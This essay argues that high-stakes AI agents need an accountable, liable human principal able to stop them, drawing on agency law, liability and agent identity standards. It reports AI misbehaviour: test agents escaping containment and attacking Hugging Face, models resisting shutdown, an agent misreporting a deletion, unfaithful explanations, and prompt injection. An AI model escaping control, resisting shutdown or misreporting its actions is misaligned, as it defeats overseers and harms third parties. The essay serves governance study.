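# Human principals for high-stakes AI agents: control, liability and the authority to stop them

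## AI agents, the parties behind them and what accountability means

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems with limited human supervision. A chatbot asked about flights only returns text, while an agent can search for a flight, fill in the booking form and pay. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. When this work goes wrong, it is often unclear who is accountable, because several companies have usually contributed to the agent and possibly none of them chose or even foresaw the harmful action.

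Under one proposal for closing this gap, an AI agent could act where an error might do serious or irreversible harm only if an identifiable person or organisation is accountable for it and can control what it does. Each party that could have prevented or reduced a harm would be liable in proportion to how much control it had. Someone would also need the recognised right to stop the agent and the means to do so.

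### The model and the agent program

A present-day agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that developers have trained on vast amounts of text and that takes text as input and produces more text as output. The products people use are systems built around models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. An agent is a system in this sense. Engineers call the software around the model a harness, a scaffold or a wrapper. A plainer name for all of this software is the *agent program*, the ordinary code that runs the model, holds its access rights and carries out the actions it requests.

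The model and the agent program work in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, repeated until the task is complete. It does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security controls for agents, explains that at each step the program sends the model the task and a history of the actions so far and their results. The model then returns either a call to a tool or a signal that the task is complete. A tool is a function that fetches information, such as an email, or has an effect outside the system, such as a bank transfer.

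A tool call is text, produced by the model, that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the supplier, amount and account for a payment. Nothing happens until the agent program reads the call, attaches a credential (a password, key or digital token that the bank will accept) and sends it. A spending cap or approval step in the program therefore applies whatever the model produces, as long as the agent cannot rewrite the program or obtain other credentials.

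*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and holds the wrapper responsible for accepting the model's recommendations and activating the tools, because the wrapper sits downstream of the model. This correctly describes where a bad action could have been stopped. But software can't pay damages, and it remains open which company or person is accountable for the wrapper.

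The agent program also shapes what the model does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites SWE-agent, a programming agent whose developers argued that the commands and feedback they gave the model materially affected its behaviour. Two firms can use the same model to build agents that behave quite differently.

Still, the model chooses the steps, and the surprises come from those choices. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user hands to the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to stock and run at a profit. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what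 staff liked, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Today's models are far more capable, but people still set the goal and the model still chooses the steps.

### The chain of parties, with a hospital as the example

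*AI could make hospital inventory counting obsolete* (Gibson, 2026) reports advice from the research firm Gartner that healthcare organisations should prepare for supply rooms in which AI and computer vision track stock and trigger replenishment. Suppose a hospital goes further and lets an AI agent choose the supplier, place the order and pay, for everything from gloves to blood thinners. At least seven kinds of party would then be connected to what the agent does.

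| Party | In the hospital example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trains the language model and sells access to it | The model's general behaviour, and who may use it |
| Agent builder | A software firm that adds the agent program and sells the result as a purchasing product | Tools, automatic checks, approval steps, logs |
| Deployer | The hospital | Whether to use the agent, for which goods, with which accounts and limits |
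| User | The procurement officer who instructs the agent | The goal, and day-to-day approvals |
| Cloud supplier | The firm whose servers run the agent program | Whether the program runs at all |
| Tool suppliers | The ordering platform, the payment service, the drug catalogue | Which requests their systems accept |
| Third party | A patient who needs the drug | Nothing |

Lawyers do not all use the same names for these roles. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. The model company and the agent builder are both providers. A deployer, here the hospital, is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues instead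 reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and call the hospital a user. The Act's definition is the better one to use because legal duties attach to it. One organisation can also hold several roles at once. For example, a hospital that writes its own agent program around a rented model is both builder and deployer.

The parties in this chain know different things. As Reed and colleagues note, the model provider knows the model's limits and failure modes but not what its customers will do with it. The hospital knows what it is buying and why, but may not know about the failure modes. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) adds that the provider sees the calls to its model but none of the agent's tools or surrounding software. More diligence by the provider would only partly solve this because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, some risks arise only once someone has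 combined a model with particular tools in a particular setting.

Suppose the agent orders heparin, a blood thinner, at ten times the intended strength, and a patient receives it. The model produced the wrong product code. The builder's program didn't check the order against the hospital's list of approved drugs, the catalogue listed two strengths under nearly the same name, and the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's sign-off a month earlier to save time. If any one of these four things had been different, the patient would probably have been fine.

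Unlike the patient, who knows which hospital to complain to, other victims may not know whose agent harmed them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

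### Two meanings of "principal"

The party behind an agent is its principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the word's older meanings in economics and law. In economics, a principal is anyone who delegates work to someone else under imperfect information. The principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows, and the agent may want something different, so the principal spends money on monitoring and incentives and still bears some loss. The standard example is shareholders delegating to managers.

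The legal definition of agency is narrower than the economic one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative 2006 statement of American common law, requires the principal to assent to the agent acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent to consent. Economists study the problem of weak control, but in law there is no agency unless the principal has a right of control. Economists also treat shareholders as principals, although in company law managers act for the company and not for its shareholders. The requirement that the agent consent is one reason lawyers dispute whether software can legally be an agent.

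In the proposal, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts and who answers for it. This is close to Reid and colleagues' definition, and it takes the idea of delegation from economics and its legal consequences from law. In the example, the hospital is the principal, while the procurement officer who clicks "approve" operates the agent on the hospital's behalf. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes the two roles because an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

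### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability have different meanings, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is the broadest term. A person is responsible for a task they have taken on or an outcome they helped to bring about, and any number of people can share that responsibility. An accountable party has to answer to a body with the right to ask for an explanation and justification of what happened, and has to accept the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation, usually to pay compensation. In the heparin case, the procurement officer was responsible for the order, the hospital's chief executive has to account for it to the board and the health regulator, and the hospital itself may be liable to the patient.

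Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. Probably nobody in the hospital's chain would meet that test for all of the agent's conduct. Some kinds of liability require less.

A party is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care towards someone it legally owes that care, and the failure causes harm. A hospital that gave an untested agent access to the pharmacy account would be an obvious defendant in a negligence claim. Under strict liability, a defendant that causes a harm the rule covers must pay, however careful it was. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, typically an employer for what an employee does in the course of work. This is hard to apply when only a program went wrong, because a program cannot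 commit a legal wrong.

Product liability law can hold the manufacturer of a defective product, and sometimes the seller, responsible for harm, often without proof of carelessness. The EU has recently revised its product liability directive. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the revised directive as treating AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says it extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. If these descriptions are right, the agent builder, and perhaps the model provider, could owe the patient compensation, though the patient would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

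### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes if an error in it can cause serious or irreversible harm to life, health, liberty, property or infrastructure. This depends on what the model is used for, not on the model itself. For example, a hospital might use the same purchasing agent to order printer paper and anaesthetics, but only ordering anaesthetics is high-stakes.

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" gives a rough minimum for severity. In the European Commission's text, it covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Before the Commission adds to the list of high-risk uses, Article 7 of the Act requires it to consider how many people a harm could affect, how easily the harm could be reversed,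 how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

Speed bears on several of the Article 7 criteria, though it is not one of them. An override does little good if the money has gone before anyone looks. The useful measure is probably how fast the agent acts relative to the time people need to notice a mistake and undo it. A buyer can return a wrong order for gloves, but an agent that can liquidate a portfolio or erase a filesystem, two of Perez's examples, may have finished before anybody reads the alert. Scale makes this worse. If the builder sells one purchasing product to two hundred hospitals, a single bad update can cause the same wrong order at all of them on the same morning.

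High-risk is a legal category in the AI Act and does not mean the same as high-stakes. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is linked to a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Buying hospital supplies does not obviously fall under any of these areas, even when a mistake could kill a patient.

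## The argument for requiring an accountable principal, and the case against it

The case for requiring an accountable principal behind every high-stakes AI agent rests on four premises:

1. When an agent does serious harm, someone must be able to explain what happened, compensate the victims and face a sanction.
2. Present AI agents cannot fill that role.
3. The people and organisations that deploy agents choose what the agents may do, and take the benefit.
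4. Liability without control is unfair and deters little, while control without liability invites carelessness.

If all four are true, a high-stakes agent needs a principal who can control it, who is liable according to that control, and who can stop it. Most of the disagreement is about whether agents could one day be held accountable themselves, and about how much control a deployer has.

### Who has asked for what

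Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* comes closest to a full statement of the demand for an accountable principal. It argues that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. The organisation should set the limits of the agent's authority in advance, and if several parties are involved, they should settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Whoever oversees the agent needs the information, authority and time to stop it.

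The think tank interface suggests dividing liability according to a scale of autonomy. At the top of the scale, where agents decide and act with minimal human intervention, developers and providers bear more of the liability because users have less control. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the principles that people should have the authority and capacity to override AI systems, and that operators should be able to shut powerful ones down promptly.

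In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) comes to a similar view from software security. Ghanem accepts that other models and automated tools can do much of the checking that people now do. That leaves people with three jobs: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for it, and halting it as a last resort.

The law already treats the power to end the relationship as part of a principal's control over a human agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment that the principal's right of control presupposes being able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship by revoking its authority. A human agent will usually stop when told their authority has been revoked, but software keeps acting until someone withdraws its credentials or halts the program.

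### Explaining, paying and facing a sanction

In the heparin case, the doctors need an explanation quickly, because other patients may be receiving the same product. The injured patient needs money for care. The prospect of a sanction should have given someone a reason to prevent the error.

The same party doesn't have to do all three. A public fund could pay the patient without anyone being liable, and an outside investigator could piece together the explanation. But a fund gives nobody a reason to bring back the pharmacist's sign-off. For the argument to work, somebody with influence over the agent must lose something when it does harm.

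An agent can produce an explanation of what it did, but *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, reviews evidence that the explanation may not match what happened. In a 2023 study, the position of the correct option in the worked examples biased models' answers, and the models gave plausible reasons that never mentioned it. The paper also describes an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the running session.

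Even an accurate log may not show whether an agent has drifted from its goal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, no monitor that reads only the records can classify both correctly. If the agent's log describes a product as approved, someone still has to check the hospital's list to find out whether it was. Explaining what the agent did therefore depends on people who hold records outside it.

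Agents are even less able to pay compensation or bear sanctions. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, adds that an agent cannot make agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. Air Canada nevertheless argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, in a case that Li and colleagues recount. The chatbot had told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument.

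Developers can retrain a model or shut it down, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) treats these as engineering repairs, not sanctions. Unlike a model, a scientist deciding whether to weaken a check to make a simulation look successful has a career that this might damage, and knowing that affects the decision.

Copying makes punishment even harder. People can't easily change their fingerprints or social ties, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another.

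All this describes agents under present law. A legislature could let an agent own a bank account, just as legislatures once let companies own property, and some of the main rival proposals would do something close to that.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, it is usually clear who is responsible. In the car example that Leibo and colleagues take from him, the manufacturer may be at fault if the brakes fail because they were badly installed, and the driver is responsible if the car works as specified. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently predict and control. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so nobody would be responsible for some harms.

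The usual reply is that there is no gap, because someone always chose to deploy the machine. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who says the founding principle of agency law is that a principal who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice.

The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 are a good test of this reply. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each of them, but the agents were still pursuing the task OpenAI had set. As DeBardeleben points out, OpenAI had instructed them to pursue advanced hacking, made them less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed.

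The reply seems right about liability. The hospital couldn't have foreseen the particular wrong product code, but it could have foreseen that an agent with access to the pharmacy account would sometimes order the wrong strength. The reply is less convincing about moral blame. If the hospital had tested the agent thoroughly and kept the pharmacist's check, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for a freak error, though strict liability could still make the hospital pay.

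In practice, the problem is often that too many parties made choices. Cheong and colleagues note that the same harmful output could result from poor testing, knowingly exposing users to a risk, or a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. Without internal logs, an outsider can't tell which. Leibo and colleagues worry that responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

The claim that deployers choose what agents do also needs some qualification, because the builder and the model provider shape those actions and profit from them too. Kolt cites Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. A better premise would cover everyone who makes such choices for gain, with the deployer as the party a victim can most easily find.

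An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compares agents that nobody owns or can control any longer to wild animals. A fox poses little danger, while a wolf could empty someone's crypto wallet. The interviewee's examples of harm so far are fairly small, such as agents deleting people's emails en masse. Somebody presumably launched each of these agents, but victims can't sue a person they can't find, which is a reason to identify the principal before an agent starts work.

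### Matching liability to control

Suppose a pharmacist's check costs a hospital $4 per order, and without it one order in 100,000 causes $1 million of harm. The check prevents an average of $10 of harm per order, so it is worth having. A hospital liable for all of the harm will keep the check, but one liable for only a quarter has a financial reason to drop it, because doing so saves $4 per order and adds only $2.50 to its expected liability.

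If the law made the cloud supplier liable for all of the harm, the supplier could do little except raise its prices or turn hospitals away, because it can't tell an order for heparin from an order for gloves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) similarly argues that if nobody could practicably have prevented a harm, making the human user pay deters nothing and may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective".

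In high-stakes uses, there is still reason to hold the deployer liable for errors that no extra care would have prevented, because it could have used the agent less or kept it away from dangerous goods. A hospital that must pay for every heparin error, avoidable or not, has a reason to let the agent order gloves and leave heparin to the pharmacist. An injured patient also needs compensation whether or not the error was avoidable.

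Tying liability to the control people exercise can give them a reason to exercise less. Arbel and colleagues observe that a user nominally controls an agent throughout, since they can review every step or shut it down, but that most software engineers let it work as it sees fit and intervene only if the result is unsatisfactory. More of them would do this if it reduced their liability, so liability should depend on the control a party could have exercised, whether or not it did.

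Liability also applies only after a failure. DeBardeleben distinguishes who pays for the failure from what prevents a bad action in the first place. The hospital's legal exposure prevents nothing until somebody turns it into a spending limit, an approval step or a working way to stop the agent.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to trace AI agents to humans, but argue that this will not be enough. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user taps "yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Dozens of AI processes took part, some no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

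They distinguish two problems. *Thin identity* means tying each action to a human principal, which the principal requirement needs. *Thick identity* means working out which AI processes together form one actor with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They explain the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, so a court has to punish both.

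Arbel and colleagues argue for punishing the agent itself, even if its owner can pay, by comparing it to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should be liable if a manager ordered the killing, or if the company could easily have prevented it through better hiring or monitoring. But no employer can watch every employee all the time. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, the employee, who is best placed to prevent the murder, would have nothing to fear. Similarly, even careful users will often not know an agent's goals, and checking its every decision could cost more than the agent is worth.

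Their remedy is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Anything an AI process did with the company's digital credentials would count as the company's act, so the company couldn't argue in its defense that a subordinate process had exceeded its instructions.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve thick identity without anyone looking inside the AI systems. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so a system that controls the company's assets has a reason to share control only with systems that pursue the same goals. Companies that share control carelessly will lose their assets and fail. A court could make the company pay without having to count the AIs.

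The scheme is ingenious, and it keeps the human principal, since every A-corp has a known owner. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public. They also outline a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

It is less clear that fines would change what the agents do. Cheong and colleagues think liability can't influence a system governed entirely by its training and instructions. Arbel and colleagues answer that a competent agent doesn't need to fear a fine to take it into account, as long as it has learned that the fine would make its goal harder to reach. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal incentives.

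They are probably right about a long-running agent that manages a budget. But court cases can take years, and an agent that exists for twenty minutes to place an order may have finished long before any fine is imposed. The business failures that eliminate careless A-corps also come after the harm, such as a hospital patient's overdose.

Giving agents something to lose might also make them harder to stop. DeBardeleben warns that a system with strong incentives to preserve itself might resist shutdown or conceal defects. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that they would never run again. They answer that an AI system with a lawful way to build up assets gains less from going rogue, and that courts can confiscate assets they can see. A-corps do not exist yet, so nobody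 has tested whether these benefits would outweigh the danger.

A-corp owners would have limited liability, so they would normally lose no more than their stake in the company. A hospital could move its drug purchasing into an A-corp holding $50,000, and an injured patient could then recover only a fraction of the cost of care. Courts can set the limit aside when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and owners would still be liable for their own negligence. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. For high-stakes uses, it seems safer to start with unlimited liability, or to require enough capital or insurance from the beginning.

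### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and hand out as needed. A court could allow lawsuits against an AI agent without deciding whether the agent is conscious or should vote. There are precedents for this. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, partly in recognition of its place in Māori life. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

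They conclude that requiring an owner or guardian for every agent would not be sufficient. An owner might escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent decided. Or there might be no owner, because an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers could keep running for years after its owner dies. Such an agent might be useful, for example as a trusted judge of disputes, until it or the world around it changed.

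The first problem exists only if the law accepts the owner's excuse, and a rule that holds deployers responsible for the decision to deploy would remove it. The orphaned agent is a real gap in the proposal, which has to provide for a principal's death or bankruptcy. It could require the agent to pass to a new principal by a deadline or stop, with a managed handover if stopping would do harm. Some people would evade this rule, but the same people would probably evade a duty to register their agents as legal persons.

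The comparison with ships also works better when there is an owner. Arresting a ship is effective because the ship is valuable and can't be copied, so its owner has a reason to come to court. A seized copy of an agent may be worth almost nothing, and other copies can keep running. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that courts could instead seize an agent's registered right to operate. They also suggest requiring agents to have capital or insurance, modelled on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings, which capped the owner's liability. These measures could usefully supplement a human principal, but without one the victim can recover only what is in the fund.

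The Future of Life Institute takes the opposite position and lists "no AI personhood" among its declaration's principles.

### Not building fully autonomous agents

Some critics think that no principal could make certain agents acceptable. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, because the risks to people grow as people give up more control. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes some designs, including systems that can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It also calls for review before development when it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system.

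Requiring a principal who can stop an agent already amounts to a ban on deploying agents that resist being stopped in high-stakes settings. A ban on developing such agents would differ mainly in applying earlier. A rule about deployment comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during an internal test.

The case for not building an agent is strongest when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for or too fast for anyone to stop. It is much weaker for a purchasing agent, because spending limits and a pharmacist's approval can contain most of the danger.

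### An organisation or a named person?

A principal can be a person or an organisation, but an organisation is usually better able to pay. A hospital, for example, has assets and insurance, and will still exist after the employee who set up the agent has left. If its procurement officer were the principal, the hospital could pass the blame to someone with little power to change the system.

Organisations are harder to punish, though. Courts hold companies vicariously liable for their employees and have attributed the intentions of senior officers to the company itself. But lawyers still argue about whether fines can deter an entity with "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", an old phrase that Arbel and colleagues quote. The cost may fall on shareholders or taxpayers instead of the manager at fault. The Future of Life Institute wants criminal liability for executives responsible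 for certain egregious harms.

A sensible arrangement would make the organisation liable and put a named person in control of the agent. Li and colleagues ask whether the responsible party has the evidence it needs and the authority to review, override and abort. A hospital could put its chief pharmacist in charge of the agent's drug purchases, as long as the pharmacist can suspend the agent without first asking the finance department. In a one-person business, the owner would both be liable and control the agent.

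### What the requirement would cost

Requiring a principal could slow agents down. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems looked for software flaws under a strict rule against human involvement. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They would presumably have been much slower if a person had approved every step.

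But an accountable principal doesn't have to approve every step. Each entry in that contest had a known team that could have answered for it. The requirement slows an agent down only when its principal couldn't otherwise keep control of it, and in some of those cases the speed is part of the danger.

The burden on small users may be more serious. A large hospital group can afford insurance, monitoring and someone on call at night, but a village pharmacy may not be able to. There seem to be no good estimates of how many small users would have to give up their agents. The pharmacy could still use an agent to buy packaging, because the requirement applies only to high-stakes uses. Similarly, Arbel and colleagues point out that identity checks are stricter for banks than for coffee shops.

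The agent builder could also monitor and stop agents on behalf of many small customers, and accept the liability that comes with that control. Small customers could then still use high-stakes agents, but a few large firms would control many more of those agents.

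## How an agent is tied to a named principal

A victim can hold a principal to account only if something connects the agent's action to that principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this connection identity binding. It involves verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares it to a car's number plate, which leads to the driver through a registry. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when someone needs it, for example to bring a legal claim.

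An agent that logs in with a person's password has no identifier of its own. If a hospital gives its AI purchasing agent the procurement officer's password, a drug wholesaler sees only the officer's login. It can't tell that software placed the order, or how much the hospital allowed the software to spend. The hospital also can't cut the agent off without changing the officer's password.

### Delegating authority step by step

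South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose giving the agent its own credentials, using two standards that are already common on the web. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another, as when a calendar reads someone's flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. Both work by means of tokens, which are small digital records that a service can check. In the hospital, their scheme would work roughly like this:

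1. The procurement officer logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. The provider issues an ID token for the officer.
2. The officer registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets an ID token of its own, with a unique identifier and perhaps some facts about its abilities and limits.
3. The officer signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. For example, it might allow orders from the hospital's approved drug list, up to $5,000 each, until midnight on Friday.
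4. The agent presents the delegation token to the wholesaler with each order.
5. The wholesaler checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and compares the order with the scope. It rejects an order for $6,000.
6. The wholesaler logs the order together with the token. The token can include a web address for sending these records back to the hospital.
7. If something goes wrong, the officer revokes the token and the wholesaler refuses further orders.

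The scheme ties the agent to the human who delegated the task, but here the principal is the hospital. So the wholesaler also needs proof that the officer works for the hospital and had the authority to let an agent buy drugs.

The initial identity check also matters. South and colleagues would allow a principal to be identified by a link to an email account, which is probably enough for a restaurant booking. But anyone can open an email account under a false name. Before a wholesaler accepts orders for blood thinners, it should know the hospital's legal identity, and that identity should have been checked about as carefully as a bank checks a new business customer's.

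*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. In the heparin case, the agent could have ordered ten times the intended strength with a valid token and within its spending limit. The log would have led the doctors to the source of the order quickly, but only a scope that listed the permitted strengths would have prevented it.

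### Writing the scope

South and colleagues distinguish limits on an agent's resources, such as files, accounts and tools, from limits on its tasks. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably. If a folder is read-only, the agent can't change it, whatever the model produces. Task limits are harder to enforce because a job like "keep the pharmacy stocked" doesn't correspond to a fixed list of operations.

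Plain-language instructions are easier to write than formal rules, but a model may misread a phrase like "sensitive data". An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or email that the model then follows, which is known as prompt injection. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user checks before they take effect. For example, if a user allows access to a project's folders but not to its financial records, the model drafts a rule that lists which folders are allowed and which are blocked. The user may still miss a mistake in a long list.

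### When an agent creates other agents

An agent often splits a job among sub-agents. The hospital's agent might start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to place orders. The one comparing prices needs to read the catalogue but does not need access to the payment account. A sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that created it, should have less if its task allows, and should lose its authority no later than its parent does.

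This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In an example from South and colleagues, Alice, a project-management agent, asks Bob, an accounting agent, for financial data and describes its user's limits in ordinary language. Bob replies with a precise version of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. Alice or the user approves this version, and it goes into the log.

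Narrowing each sub-agent's scope isn't enough to enforce a cumulative limit, such as a budget. Suppose the hospital's agent may spend $5,000 in total and gives each of ten sub-agents a $5,000 limit. No sub-agent has a higher limit than its parent, but together they could spend $50,000. To prevent this, the agent has to divide its budget among them, or the payment service has to keep a running total for the whole group. Revocation also has to cover the whole group, because sub-agents whose tokens still work can keep placing orders after the hospital cancels the parent's token.

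An ordinary OAuth token works for a single service, so it can't connect an agent's activity across services or a sub-agent to its creator, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. Each instance's ID could link to the instances that created it and to any it has created.

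They illustrate this with a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents at several companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But investigators might also be able to trace the calls to the user through internet addresses, so in this case the IDs may only save time. A user could also break the links by manually copying one instance's inputs into a new one.

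### Registering agents

An agent's ID is only as reliable as the information behind it, which is one argument for a registry. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the legal right to do so.

The paper proposes an independent registry that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each of an agent's acts in real time against machine-readable legal terms. Only registered agents could take part in the economy, and organisations would be expected to refuse unregistered ones.

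An agent with unclear ownership could not meet this condition. If the hospital and the firm that built its purchasing agent each thought the other was responsible, they would have to settle that before the agent bought anything. This seems to be the main advantage of a registry, since they would otherwise have the same argument after a patient had been hurt. But allowing several legal persons per agent could bring the ambiguity back, unless the registry also shows what each one is responsible for.

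An agent's authority should also lapse by default. If its credential expires or it stops reporting to the registry, services should refuse its requests until a principal renews its authority. Otherwise, a forgotten hospital agent could keep its access to the pharmacy account for years. A network fault could cut off an agent that was working properly, however, so critical uses would need a fallback.

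All this is still a proposal. The paper's open questions include who would govern the registry and how to test the design in practice.

### What NIST has done so far

The US standards agency NIST has taken a more modest approach, starting from existing standards. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) outlined a possible project to show organisations how to tell agents from people, link each agent to a specific user, and log what it does. They also asked the public several difficult questions, such as how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

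*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration was still only planned in November. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, though its frameworks often influence regulators and buyers.

The project will start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Starting there is sensible because an organisation can see and control its own systems, but a drug wholesaler's problem is mostly with other people's agents.

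Some of the remaining work is not specific to AI. A NIST blog post based on the public comments describes many of the weaknesses as decades-old problems in identity management. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026).

The US government doesn't yet have a common system for its own agents, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). *AI Identity* found no technical standard anywhere that covers the whole life of a delegation.

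### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not customers presenting credentials. Hugging Face stopped them four days before OpenAI recognised them as its own.

Establishing how many agents had participated took longer. The initial account described a single system. In late August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Perez cites their figures of roughly 1,200 agents involved in the incident, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

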